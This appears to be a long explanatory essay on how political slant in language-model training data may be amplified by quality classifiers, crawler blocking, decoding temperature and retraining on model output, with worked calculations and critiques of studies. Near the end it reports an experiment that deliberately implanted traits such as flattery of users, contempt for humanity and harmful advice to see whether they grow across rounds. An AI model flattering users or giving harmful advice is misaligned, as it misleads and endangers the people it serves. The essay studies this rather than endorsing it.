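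Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, other things being equal, while writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. Likewise, the scores of essays from an English exam depended far more on the question answered than on the examiners' mark, averaging 74 for a question about advertising and 5 for one about guided tours.

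This is evidence about social origin and topic, not party, because Gururangan and colleagues did not know the students' political views. In an appendix, they tested one political variable, the Republican share of each county's vote in 2016. A Republican share ten points higher was associated with a score 1.1 points lower, and once the vote was included, home values and rural location no longer had a significant effect. The researchers left the vote out of their main analysis because all these variables overlap heavily, and because they find wealth and geography a more plausible explanation of how students write than their parents' politics.

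The proposed explanation is probably right, but it hardly matters for the political mix. If rural writers tend to lean right, a filter that discards more rural writing also discards more right-leaning text, whatever the classifier was responding to. However, most school newspaper articles are about sports, exams and school events, so losing them doesn't change the political balance. We would need to know that the same gap exists among political texts before turning the result into a keep rate.

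To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that it does, and that a text's score is its chance of being kept. A county that voted 70% Republican would then have a keep rate 4.6 percentage points below that of a county that voted 30% Republican. This gap multiplies the odds between the two counties' texts by 1.16 if the average keep rate is 30%, and by 1.06 if it is 80%. If the same multipliers applied to left and right as a whole, a 55% share would rise to 58.7% in the first case and 56.4% in the second. These are high estimates, because every county has voters of both parties.

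The GPT-3 filter did not favor reliable news over unreliable news, so its lopsidedness can't be defended as a way to remove unreliable text. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from sites they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. An article suggesting that the global elite wished to "cull the masses" through the pandemic was fluent and read like news, and it received 98 out of 100.

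In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They compared ten filters, six for quality and four that check whether a page is in English. In one test they kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, so a filter unaffected by topic would have kept 10% of every kind. The filter trained on Reddit's links kept 32% of the pages from news and media sites, and the one trained on Wikipedia kept 26% of those from research and university sites. Lucy and colleagues conclude that quality classifiers partly filter by topic. They also found a small tendency to discard more pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but they did not measure political leaning.

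In their comparisons, a second filter also used Wikipedia as its standard, but it measured how predictable each page was to a simple model of Wikipedia's language instead of sorting pages into two piles. This filter kept 19% of pages from religious sites, nearly twice the average, whereas religion was not among the topics the first filter favoured most. Two developers who both use Wikipedia as their model of good writing can therefore end up with different collections. A filter's preference for certain subjects could tilt the political mix either way, because the two sides write about different things. In the training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined, Christianity, gun laws and taxation were more prominent in the right-leaning texts, and gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing in the left-leaning ones.

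Newer filters select by subject as well. Wettig and colleagues examined two of the best known, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and found that both increased the share of pages about politics, along with health, science and history. A larger share of political pages does not necessarily change the balance of views among them. Choosing pages at random, but in the same mix of subjects and formats that FineWeb-Edu selects, produced 84% of that filter's benefit on standard tests, which means that much of what it scores as quality is subject and format.

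### Classifiers that learn from another model

These newer filters matter for feedback loops because, unlike GPT-3's, they take their standard of good text from a language model. FineWeb-Edu used a large model, Llama 3 70B, to rate the educational value of sample pages from 0 to 5. It then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, since the large one would cost too much to run on the entire web. DCLM's classifier looks for pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

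Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether such classifiers respond to content or to style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' averages rose by more. FineWeb-Edu scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Depending on the classifier, rewriting moved between 5% and 7% of the documents from a score of 2 or below to a pass at the usual threshold of 3.

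The ratings used to train the classifiers are partly at fault. Human annotators scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages. A language model wrote all the new versions, so the classifiers may have responded to Wikipedia's style or to the smooth prose of language models in general. Rewriting the same pages in another style would help separate the two.

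If the filter favors model-written text, it speeds up the loop described at the start, in which people republish a chatbot's answers and developers collect them for training. The odds formula applies to model-written and human-written text just as it does to left-leaning and right-leaning text. If 20% of pages are model-written and a filter keeps them at twice the rate of human-written pages, they make up 33% of the training text. Any slant in the model's answers then has more weight in the next model's training data.

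A classifier trained on a model's ratings can also close a loop of its own, without any model-written text. A model rates pages, a classifier imitates the ratings, the classifier selects the training text for a new model, and that model rates pages for the next classifier. Suppose the first model finds left-leaning pages slightly more educational. The next model's data will then lean further left than the web does. Whether the slant goes on growing depends on how strongly a model's own slant affects its ratings:

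- If the ratio of keep rates is the same in every round, say 1.5, every model's data will be 64.7% left. There is one jump and no further growth, provided each round starts again from the raw web.
- If the ratio equals the square root of the odds in the rating model's own training data, the share climbs from 55% to 57.5%, then 58.7%, and levels off just below 60%.
- If the ratio equals those odds in full, the share goes from 55% to 59.9%, 64.6% and 69.1%, and keeps rising.

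The first model in this example was trained on the unfiltered web. All three cases are hypothetical calculations. The raters are told to judge educational value, and their instructions do not mention politics, so the true effect could be close to zero. No one appears to have published an experiment that ran this loop for several rounds and tracked political leaning.

### Keep rates by political leaning

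The formula requires a keep rate for each side, but no study seems to have measured these rates for a quality filter. The closest figures concern an earlier step, in which site owners decide whether to allow AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated for political leaning. OpenAI's training crawler was disallowed by 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

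If all outlets published equal amounts and the crawler obeyed every robots.txt file, it would collect from 80.4% of left-leaning outlets and 95.9% of right-leaning ones. That ratio of 0.84 would reduce a 55% left-leaning share to 50.6%, so this step alone pushes the mix to the right. It removes neutral outlets at the highest rate. It also removes a larger share of reliable outlets than unreliable ones, since 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked the crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) similarly reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites completely block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

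The shift to the right depends on how one defines a site's leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,200 sites of all kinds by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. By this measure, 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones blocked the crawler, so the balance between them barely changes. Sites with a mixed audience still blocked it far more often, at 18.5%. The loss of these mixed-audience sites is therefore the more robust finding, and it can make the training data more partisan without shifting it left or right.

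Between 2020 and 2025, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0% in FineWeb, the collection from which FineWeb-Edu selects. This is consistent with an effect of crawler blocking, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise. The effect may also differ between companies, since some publishers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *Le Monde*, have licensing deals and admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others.

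Finished datasets give less cause for alarm than the worked example. Ceron and colleagues counted 1.77 left-leaning texts per right-leaning text in Dolma 3 and 1.66 in Dolmino 3. If Dolmino 3 were just a filtered version of Dolma 3, the filter would have kept left-leaning texts at 0.94 times the rate of right-leaning ones, a slight push to the right. In the corresponding datasets for OLMo 2, the previous version of the model, the ratio rises from 2.75 to 3.12, which would imply a relative keep rate of 1.13, a push to the left. Both relative keep rates are far from the worked example's 1.5, though they reflect differences in sources as well as filtering.

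Ceron and colleagues infer from the similar political stances of four pre-training sets that curation has only a limited effect on overall political content. The two least curated sets, The Pile and RefinedWeb, leaned the same way as both Dolma sets on foreign policy and free markets, but to significantly different degrees. However, all four sets had already gone through some selection. If all the developers' methods favour the same side, their datasets will resemble one another, and comparing them will not reveal the shared effect. Detecting it requires starting from the unfiltered web. Researchers could label a random sample of Common Crawl pages as left, right or neutral, run the published filters over it and count how many pages survive on each side. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a rebuilt version of GPT-3's are both public.

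## When a model exaggerates the majority view in its data

Filters change the political mix before training, and the mix can change again when a program turns the model's probabilities into text, even if the model has learned the mix perfectly. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photos of female health workers. Nothing in the photos shows whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, and the dataset has twice as many nurses, so a well-trained model gives "nurse" a probability of two thirds for every new photo. A program that always picks the more likely label tags every woman as a nurse, while one that picks labels at random, in proportion to their probability, tags about two thirds of them as nurses, as in the data.

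The program that never answers "doctor" labels two thirds of the photos correctly, whereas a program that draws its answers at random in the same proportions as the data is right only five ninths of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore prefer the program that exaggerates the majority.

### Temperature

Language models work the same way, but with words instead of labels. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest next word every time, and sampling draws words in proportion to their probability. A setting called temperature, *T*, covers the range in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two options, this means

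new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*).

At temperature 1, the odds between the two options don't change. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of the likelier option approaches 100%. At temperatures above 1, the two probabilities move closer together.

If 55% of the political texts a model is trained on lean left, and each answer is treated as a single choice between left and right, the odds of a left-leaning answer start at 55 to 45, or 1.22. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the odds to 1.49, so 59.9% of the answers lean left. If a second model trains only on these answers and also samples at 0.5, 69.1% of its answers lean left. A third model, trained the same way on the second's answers, leans left in 83.3% of its own.

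| Left-leaning share | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| First model's output | 55% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 100% |
| Second model's output | 55% | 57.8% | 69.1% | 100% |
| Third model's output | 55% | 59.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

A temperature of 0.8 looks harmless over three rounds, but after ten the share is 87%.

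The temperature 1 column stays at 55% only on average, because a sample of 1,000 answers will typically miss the true share by a point or two in either direction. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) argue more generally that when a model trains on exact samples of its own output, the expected change to its parameters is zero.

Exact sampling requires more than a temperature of 1, however. Sumit and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 factual questions at temperature 1, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Over the first four rounds of answers, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different words, fell by 60%. Most of the fall came from training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards the answer it sampled. The rest came from top-p sampling, a common setting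 that keeps only the most likely words, in this case those that together reach 95% probability. With one pass over each answer and top-p switched off, the entropy stayed flat, although the researchers ran that version only once. In a choice between two words, top-p at 95% would leave a 55–45 split unchanged but would remove an option with a probability of 4%.

### Why real answers follow the formula only roughly

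The program applies the temperature to each word of an answer in turn. A low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not express the most common opinion, so the effect on the slant depends on how each side words its answers. If every answer opens with "Yes" or "No", the first word determines the stance and the 59.9% figure holds. The result is different if all right-leaning answers open with the same word, while the left-leaning ones are spread evenly over five other openings, each with a probability of 11%. Greedy decoding then always gives the right-leaning answer, because 45% is more than 11%, even though most of the data lean left. At temperature 0.5, the left-leaning share falls to 23%.

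In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out the underlying mathematical problem, which is that applying a temperature at each step is not the same as applying it once to the complete text.

Averaging over questions also hides part of the effect. When Che and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations, 78.6% of the main characters were women under exact sampling and 81.7% under greedy decoding, far from the 100% in the table. This is probably because greedy decoding pushes each occupation towards its own majority, which is female for some and male for others. The same could happen in politics. If a model's answers are 90% left-leaning on 55 questions and 90% right-leaning on another 45, sampling gives 54% left-leaning answers overall and greedy decoding gives 55%, even though greedy decoding removes the minority view on every question.

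Some software departs from the model's probabilities in other ways. Diffusion language models, a newer type, fill in words throughout a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The default program for one of them, LLaDA, draws a word for every gap but keeps the most probable ones first, so unlikely words are less likely to end up in the text. The model gave a 66% probability to a female main character in a story about a manager, but the program produced one in only 21% of stories. On a set of international opinion questions, programs of this kind almost always gave the same answer to 14–16% of the questions, even at temperature 1.

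Raising the temperature doesn't remove a lean the model has learned. *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured Biden across 1,000 separate queries, and still did as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. This is consistent with the temperature formula, under which a 90% preference would still be 81% at temperature 1.5.

### A limit on how far the loop can go

In the loop described at the start, each round adds *m* new human examples and *k* examples from the latest model to a growing pool of data. Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the model's output can move from the original human data. The limit depends on consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated with error δ if the average bias of the model's output differs from that of its training data by at most δ, whatever mix of labels the data contain. Sampling from a well-trained model keeps δ small. Always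 choosing the most likely answer does not guarantee a small δ, and in the example of the nurses the difference is a third.

If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, then in every round

amplification ≤ ((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ.

Suppose δ is 0.02. With equal amounts of human and model text (*k* = *m*), the limit is 0.04, so a model that starts from data that is 55% left-leaning cannot exceed 59% on average, however many rounds follow. With nine model texts for every human one (*k* = 9*m*), the limit is 0.20, which caps the average at 75%. Without new human text, there is no limit.

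The proof shows that the pool never moves further than *k*δ/*m* from the human data. The pool starts at a distance of zero. If it is within the limit in one round, the next model's output is at a distance of at most *k*δ/*m* + δ, which equals (*m* + *k*)δ/*m*. The new batch mixes *k* of these texts with *m* human texts at a distance of zero, so its average distance is at most *k*/(*m* + *k*) times that, which is *k*δ/*m* again. Since the old pool and the new batch are both within the limit, the combined pool is too. The model trained on it can add at most one more δ, which gives the bound. The size of the original pool does not appear in the formula, so a large stock of old human text slows the drift but does not lower the limit.

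The model in the earlier example, which always adds ten points, reached this limit exactly. Because *k* equalled *m*, the bound was 20 points, and the output levelled off at 75%.

The error caused by temperature depends on how much of the data is left-leaning. At a temperature of 0.5, it is 4.9 points when the data are 55% left-leaning and peaks at 15 points when they are about 74% left-leaning. Because δ has to cover every mix, it is 0.15, and with *k* = *m* the bound allows the output to reach 85% left-leaning. Calculating the loop round by round gives almost the same result, with the pool settling at about 69% and the output at about 84%. The new human text keeps the output from reaching 100%, but a 10-point slant in the human data still becomes a slant of about 67 points in the answers.

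### Three experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks, beginning with labelling small synthetic pictures, half of which showed dogs. They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of the model's predictions that were "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Its accuracy improved as the dataset grew. The stable share of "dog" predictions is surprising because the classifier always picks the most likely label. The researchers attribute it to an earlier finding that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, its predictions for hard-to-distinguish pictures tend to have the same mix of labels as the training data, much as if it were sampling labels.

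Gender labels were far less stable. The second task used photos of people doing things such as cooking, and the researchers tracked activities in which women made up 60–80% of the people shown. The average in the data was about 70%, but the first model already labelled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photos, and 95% when it labelled half. The bound is useless here because five times the initial error of 20 points is 100. In activities with a male majority, the share labelled female fell from 20–40% in the data to below 10%. Both stereotypes grew, shifting the labels in opposite directions, so a count of men and women over all the photos would have missed much of the change.

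For text, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to complete sentences from the web, many of them offensive. Each round added 5,000 completions, 4,000 of them written by the model. One version used top-p sampling, and the other used beam search, which here followed ten continuations at once and returned the most probable one.

| | Human completions | Sampling, first to last round | Beam search, first to last round |
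|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated toxic | 23% | 14.5% to 14.5% | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | not reported | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Most human completions were not toxic, so beam search still exaggerated the majority when it made the text less toxic. Quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive text, more than doubled and exceeded the predicted limit. This does not refute the theorem, because the researchers estimated δ from the first model's error, and the true δ, which covers every possible mix of data, can be larger. Sampling wasn't perfectly calibrated either, as text from its first model was 8.5 points less toxic than the human text.

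To test their explanation, the researchers trained the beam-search model five times as long, so that it fitted its training data much more closely. Its final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the share of its five-token sequences that appeared in the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

None of these tasks involved politics, although other researchers have since retrained models on political news. The three experiments make it plausible that sampling is safer than searching for the most likely text, but the stable image classifier shows that the decoding method alone doesn't determine the outcome.

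### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that the questions never change. This is reasonable for photo tagging, because a tagging tool hardly affects what people photograph, but political questions change with the news. Suppose a model's answers are 80% left-leaning on climate and 30% left-leaning on immigration, exactly as in its data. If users ask about both equally often, 55% of the answers lean left. If a hot summer raises climate's share of the questions to 70%, 65% of the answers lean left. The pool then receives more left-leaning text, even though the model does not exaggerate the slant of its data on either topic.

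The bound also assumes only one model, but several companies collect text from the same web. A company whose chatbot writes 10% of new text might calculate (*m* + *k*)/*m* as 1.11. If its competitors' models write another 40%, the correct factor is 2. The effects of models that lean in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but models trained on similar data probably err in similar directions.

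Finally, the bound assumes that the *k* model texts are a random sample of the model's output, but people choose what to post. If users publish a larger share of the left-leaning answers they receive than of the right-leaning ones, they shift the mix as a filter with unequal keep rates does. Taori and Hashimoto list this selection, changes in human behaviour and loops between several systems as topics for future work. Some experiments may have found little amplification because they lacked such selection. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated training on a model's own output usually did not amplify its traits, but warns that amplification can easily occur if user feedback keeps rewarding a trait.

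### Exaggeration when models imitate people

Many users ask a chatbot to write in someone's voice, often their own. In these cases, the model may exaggerate the majority view within that person's political group. If most Republicans hold a view, the model may give it to nearly every Republican it imitates, and it may do the same with views held by most Democrats when it imitates Democrats.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, measured this on ten questions from an American election survey. They asked six models where each party stood on scales such as public against private health insurance, and compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves. They expressed the exaggeration as a number γ:

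estimate for a party = its supporters' average + γ × (its supporters' average − the other side's average).

An accurate estimate has a γ of 0. If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a γ of 0.44, the figure for human guesses, puts the Republican party at 5.9. GPT-4's γ of 0.89 puts it at 6.8. The other models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, with large differences between questions. Part of the gap between the estimates and supporters' averages may not be exaggeration, because a party can hold more extreme positions than its supporters. The comparison with human guesses is more informative because people answered the same question about the parties, and every model's average γ was higher than theirs.

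Newer models show a similar pattern when they answer as individual voters. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four Claude and Llama models the profiles of real survey respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in the respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

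Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that simulated voters' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real voters' opinions. The most extreme of their three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, more than doubled the gap between the parties and reduced the spread of opinion within each party to 41% of the spread among real voters.

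In the same study, Bang and colleagues sharpened the answers with the power formula above, and each party's simulated voters converged on its most common set of answers. The usual ways to add variety, including a higher temperature, weakened the excessive correlations but made the simulated voters inconsistent. When one model's simulated voters were asked the same question again, their answers were only 33–59% as consistent as those of real people asked ten days apart. Random variation therefore can't replace the stable differences between people who vote for the same party.

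Decoding explains only part of the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues also asked the models for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. This reproduced the population's overall opinions much better, but the models still tied opinions too closely to politics and other group traits, so some of the exaggeration must come from the associations they have learned.

Other results are mixed or point the opposite way. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found that separate simulations of individuals returned the most probable answer with little variation. But when asked for the distribution of opinion within a group, the model made ideological groups look less uniform than they are. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) found that, in simulated social networks, some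 models overstated how much contact Republican voters have with fellow Republicans, while smaller models understated it.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to the feedback loop, had six models reply to political posts on X in place of 1,186 real users and compared the replies with what those users had written. Given 30 of a user's posts and their profile text, DeepSeek took the Republican side in 95% of its replies for Republicans. For users with no clear leaning, only 13% of its replies were neutral. Some partisan hashtags, such as #MAGA, appeared 10 to 15 times as often as in the real replies. When DeepSeek received only a score for the user's political leaning, 45% of its replies for Republicans took their side, and 71% of its replies for neutral users were neutral. A chatbot given a user's earlier posts may therefore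 exaggerate more than one given only the user's political leaning.

Exaggerating both sides polarises the text more than it slants it. If 55 left-leaning and 45 right-leaning users each take their own side in 80% of their posts, 53% of all the posts lean left. If chatbots write the posts and take the user's side 95% of the time, the left-leaning share rises only to 54.5%, while the share of posts that go against the user's side falls from 20% to 5%. The slant would change more if the exaggeration were uneven. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

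## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

Several more groups have tested the feedback loop in experiments. Two tracked political slant, which grew in both. A third tracked seven other traits in newer models and found that they rarely grew stronger. All the experiments also had to deal with model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on model-written text.

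### How repeated copying loses variety

Models lose some variety even if each one learns its data perfectly. Suppose each model writes *n* texts by sampling and the next model learns only from those. A view that makes up a share *q* of the data is missing from all *n* texts with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a view found in one text in a thousand and a set of 1,518 texts, that probability is 22%, and once the view is gone, no later model can learn it from the data. Common views survive, but a view's share *p* changes at random in each round, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

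Neither effect favours the left or the right. If 55% of the original texts lean left, ten rounds with 1,518 texts each would typically leave the share about four points above or below 55%, with either direction equally likely. Sampling alone would therefore reduce variety and make the slant drift randomly rather than steadily in one direction.

Real models also make learning errors that build up. The best-known demonstration of collapse, by Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* (2024), used a small model, OPT-125M. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained models on logical expressions because a program can check whether these are correct. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and the loss of variety depended on how much of the training data the models had written. Fresh data slowed the loss but didn't stop it. Fu, Wang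 and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, proved for one simplified setting that a constant share of real data makes the loop converge. The two results are compatible because a loop can lose some variety before it converges.

### GPT-2 on balanced political news

Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the most direct political test in *Bias Amplification* (2024, revised December 2025). They took 1,518 articles published by American news outlets from 2012 to 2018. A third came from outlets that the rating company AllSides places on the left, a third from outlets in the centre and a third from outlets on the right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to produce generation 0.

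Generation 0 then produced a synthetic version of every article. It received the headline, then each 64-token block of the original text in turn, and predicted the next 64 tokens each time. The researchers joined the predictions and trained generation 1 on the resulting 1,518 articles. Generation 1 produced its own versions from the same originals, and the process continued up to generation 10. The prompts therefore came from balanced human news in every round, and only the training text changed.

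To measure slant, the researchers trained a classifier on the rest of the same news collection to label articles as left, centre or right. On human-written test articles, it scored 0.92 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three labels equal weight. If a model reproduced the balanced data exactly, the classifier would label a third of its articles as right-leaning.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. The right-leaning share was 53.7% at generation 0, after training on balanced news, then peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and levelled off. The centrist share stayed at roughly 35%, so almost no left-leaning articles remained by the peak.

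The right-leaning share rose from 46.8% to 53.7% after training on balanced news, but the right's lead over the left may not have changed. If the centrist share at generation 0 was already about 35%, about 11% of articles leaned left, and the right led by about 42 points, the same as in the original GPT-2. In that case, the training had moved articles out of the centre in both directions. The later rise is harder to dismiss, because the right-leaning share grew by almost 14 points over six rounds, while random drift would typically produce a change of about three.

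Wang, Wu and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Overfitting.** They trained for 25 passes over the data instead of five, following Taori and Hashimoto's finding that a closer fit to the data makes a loop more stable. This reduced the growth in early generations but not in later ones, and the text deteriorated further.
- **Preservation.** They mixed 10% of the real articles into each round. At generation 10, 41.9% of the output leaned right.
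- **Accumulation.** They kept the real articles and all earlier synthetic ones in the training data. The figure at generation 10 was 42.7%.

Preservation and accumulation also prevented model collapse. Both left the model less right-leaning than the original GPT-2, though still well above a third.

In a second set-up, the researchers started from 1,518 centrist articles and again kept 10% of the real ones in each round. The text stayed coherent, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% at generation 0 to 88.2% at generation 10. They conclude that slant can grow without model collapse and that the two have different causes.

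For further evidence, the researchers compared the weights of 9,216 neurons across all 66 model versions they had trained. The weights of 3,243 neurons changed in step with the right-leaning share, and those of 1,033 changed in step with text quality, with 389 neurons in both groups.

### Doubts about the GPT-2 result

The classifier learned from real news, but the researchers applied it to text that was becoming incoherent. One example starts from an NBC article on why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration. The classifier rated the original as almost certainly left-leaning. By generation 4, the model was repeating that the president "is a man of action", and the classifier rated the text as almost certainly right-leaning, which seems fair. By generation 10, the text was mostly "the president" repeated. The classifier still gave a 58% probability that it leaned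 right, but a label for such repetitive text tells us little about politics.

Right-leaning output grew only in the runs where the text deteriorated. With preservation or accumulation, the text did not deteriorate, and the right-leaning share ended lower than it began. The collapse may have caused the slant, or this classifier may tend to label broken text as right-leaning. A simple check would be to garble human-written articles from all three groups in the same way and see how the classifier labels them.

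The case for slant without collapse therefore rests mainly on the centrist run, and there the remedy itself pushes the result upwards. All the preserved articles were centrist. Suppose each model exactly reproduces a mix of 10% real articles, all of them centrist, and 90% text from the previous model:

new centrist share = 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × old centrist share.

Starting from 72.9%, ten rounds of this give 90.6%, slightly more than the 88.2% the researchers measured. The output moved toward the human data and never became more centrist than that data.

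The neuron counts are weak evidence too. If the two groups were unrelated, they would share about 364 neurons by chance, close to the 389 found. This overlap is consistent with separate mechanisms, but a correlation between a neuron and a trend does not show that the neuron causes it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the neurons' activity instead of their weights, 3,062 neurons tracked slant and only two tracked quality. Their 5% threshold should produce roughly 460 false positives, so a count of two suggests a problem with the test.

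Wang, Wu and colleagues also offer a theory, in which slant grows when the change that best reduces the training error happens to point in the direction of the bias already in the model. They divide the parameters into an unbiased part and a biased part θ, and define

*c* = (θ / ‖θ‖) · ∇*L*,

where ∇*L* is the gradient, the direction in which the training error *L* rises fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a negative *c* makes the biased part larger. Nothing in the theory says how often *c* is negative for political text.

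Their simulation appears to show that this can happen without any sampling error, but it assumes the exaggeration from the start. In each round, they weighted every example by the probability that the current model gave it, and the distribution drifted towards the bias of the original data and narrowed. Weighting a model's own samples by its own probabilities squares the distribution, exactly as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. When they removed the weights, the distribution stayed the same.

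The experiment used the same kind of shortcut, generating text deterministically, which can exaggerate a majority even without retraining. The model is also small and dates from 2019, and the 66 versions come from only one run of 11 generations for each of the six conditions. I would not conclude from this that current models drift to the right, but the experiment does show that starting from balanced data does not guarantee balanced output.

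### Newer models on the same news

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, repeated the political test on newer models and added users to it. A prediction is "performative" if it changes the data collected later. For example, if a chatbot serves one group badly, people in that group may stop using it, leaving less of their data to train the next model.

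The researchers used the same news collection. They treated the right as the well-served group and the left as the badly served one, and cut the left's share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds. The cuts followed a fixed schedule, so they did not reflect real users leaving or depend on the models' performance.

Each round used 5,000 examples. Unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, the models generated their training text by sampling at temperature 1 without excluding any words. For the test, each model continued 1,000 balanced articles deterministically, and a classifier labelled the continuations left or right. A parallel set of runs used human-written continuations with the same changing mix of left and right. The table gives the right-leaning share for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model.

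| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, model-written text | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Continual, human text | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Restarting, model-written text | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Restarting, human text | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

Each round of training can start from the previous round's model (continual training) or restart from the original model. After three rounds of continual training, the right-leaning share was 11.6 points higher with model-written text than with human text. With restarts, the difference was only 4 points.

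These controls make the result more convincing than the one for GPT-2. Text quality also falls here, from 2.54 to 2.25 on a three-point scale, but nearly all of the drop happens in the first round of continual training. The right-leaning share then rises another eight percentage points while quality barely changes, so deteriorating text cannot easily explain the later increase.

The departure of left-leaning users seems to matter little. When researchers kept the left's share fixed and reused the same prompts in a run with Llama 2 7B, right-leaning output still rose from 58.0% to 70.6%. It reached 74.0% when the left-leaning group shrank, and 74.6% with fresh prompts and a constant 40% from the left. Most of the growth evidently came from retraining on model-written text.

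The paper describes its initial data inconsistently. The main text gives 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, but a table and the 40% share for the left imply the reverse. If 60% of the data leaned right, the first model slightly weakened the data's slant, but if only 40% did, the first model had already reversed it.

Two further trials are relevant to feedback loops outside the laboratory. In one, half of the synthetic text came from a second model, but the right-leaning share still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% in continual training. In the other, the researchers used preference training and chose the preferred text purely for its quality. The share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the text improved.

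### Traits that mostly did not grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, a study by researchers at the University of Chicago, examines whether growth of this kind is typical. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers implanted one of seven traits in each of several models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The traits, none of which is a party-political slant, were: a mystical, blissful tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery of the user, contempt for humanity, gloom about Nvidia's share price, and a tendency to give harmful advice.

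The researchers implanted a trait by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, based on answers to 12 questions. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score rose at least 15 points above the first model's.

They tested three kinds of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, the traits usually faded or stayed level, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. For example, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but almost vanished with 26. In the second, the models wrote free-standing documents, to imitate on a small scale how web text enters pre-training. Only 12 of these 270 runs showed amplification, and some traits that grew when each round used 30 documents stopped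 growing when it used 50.

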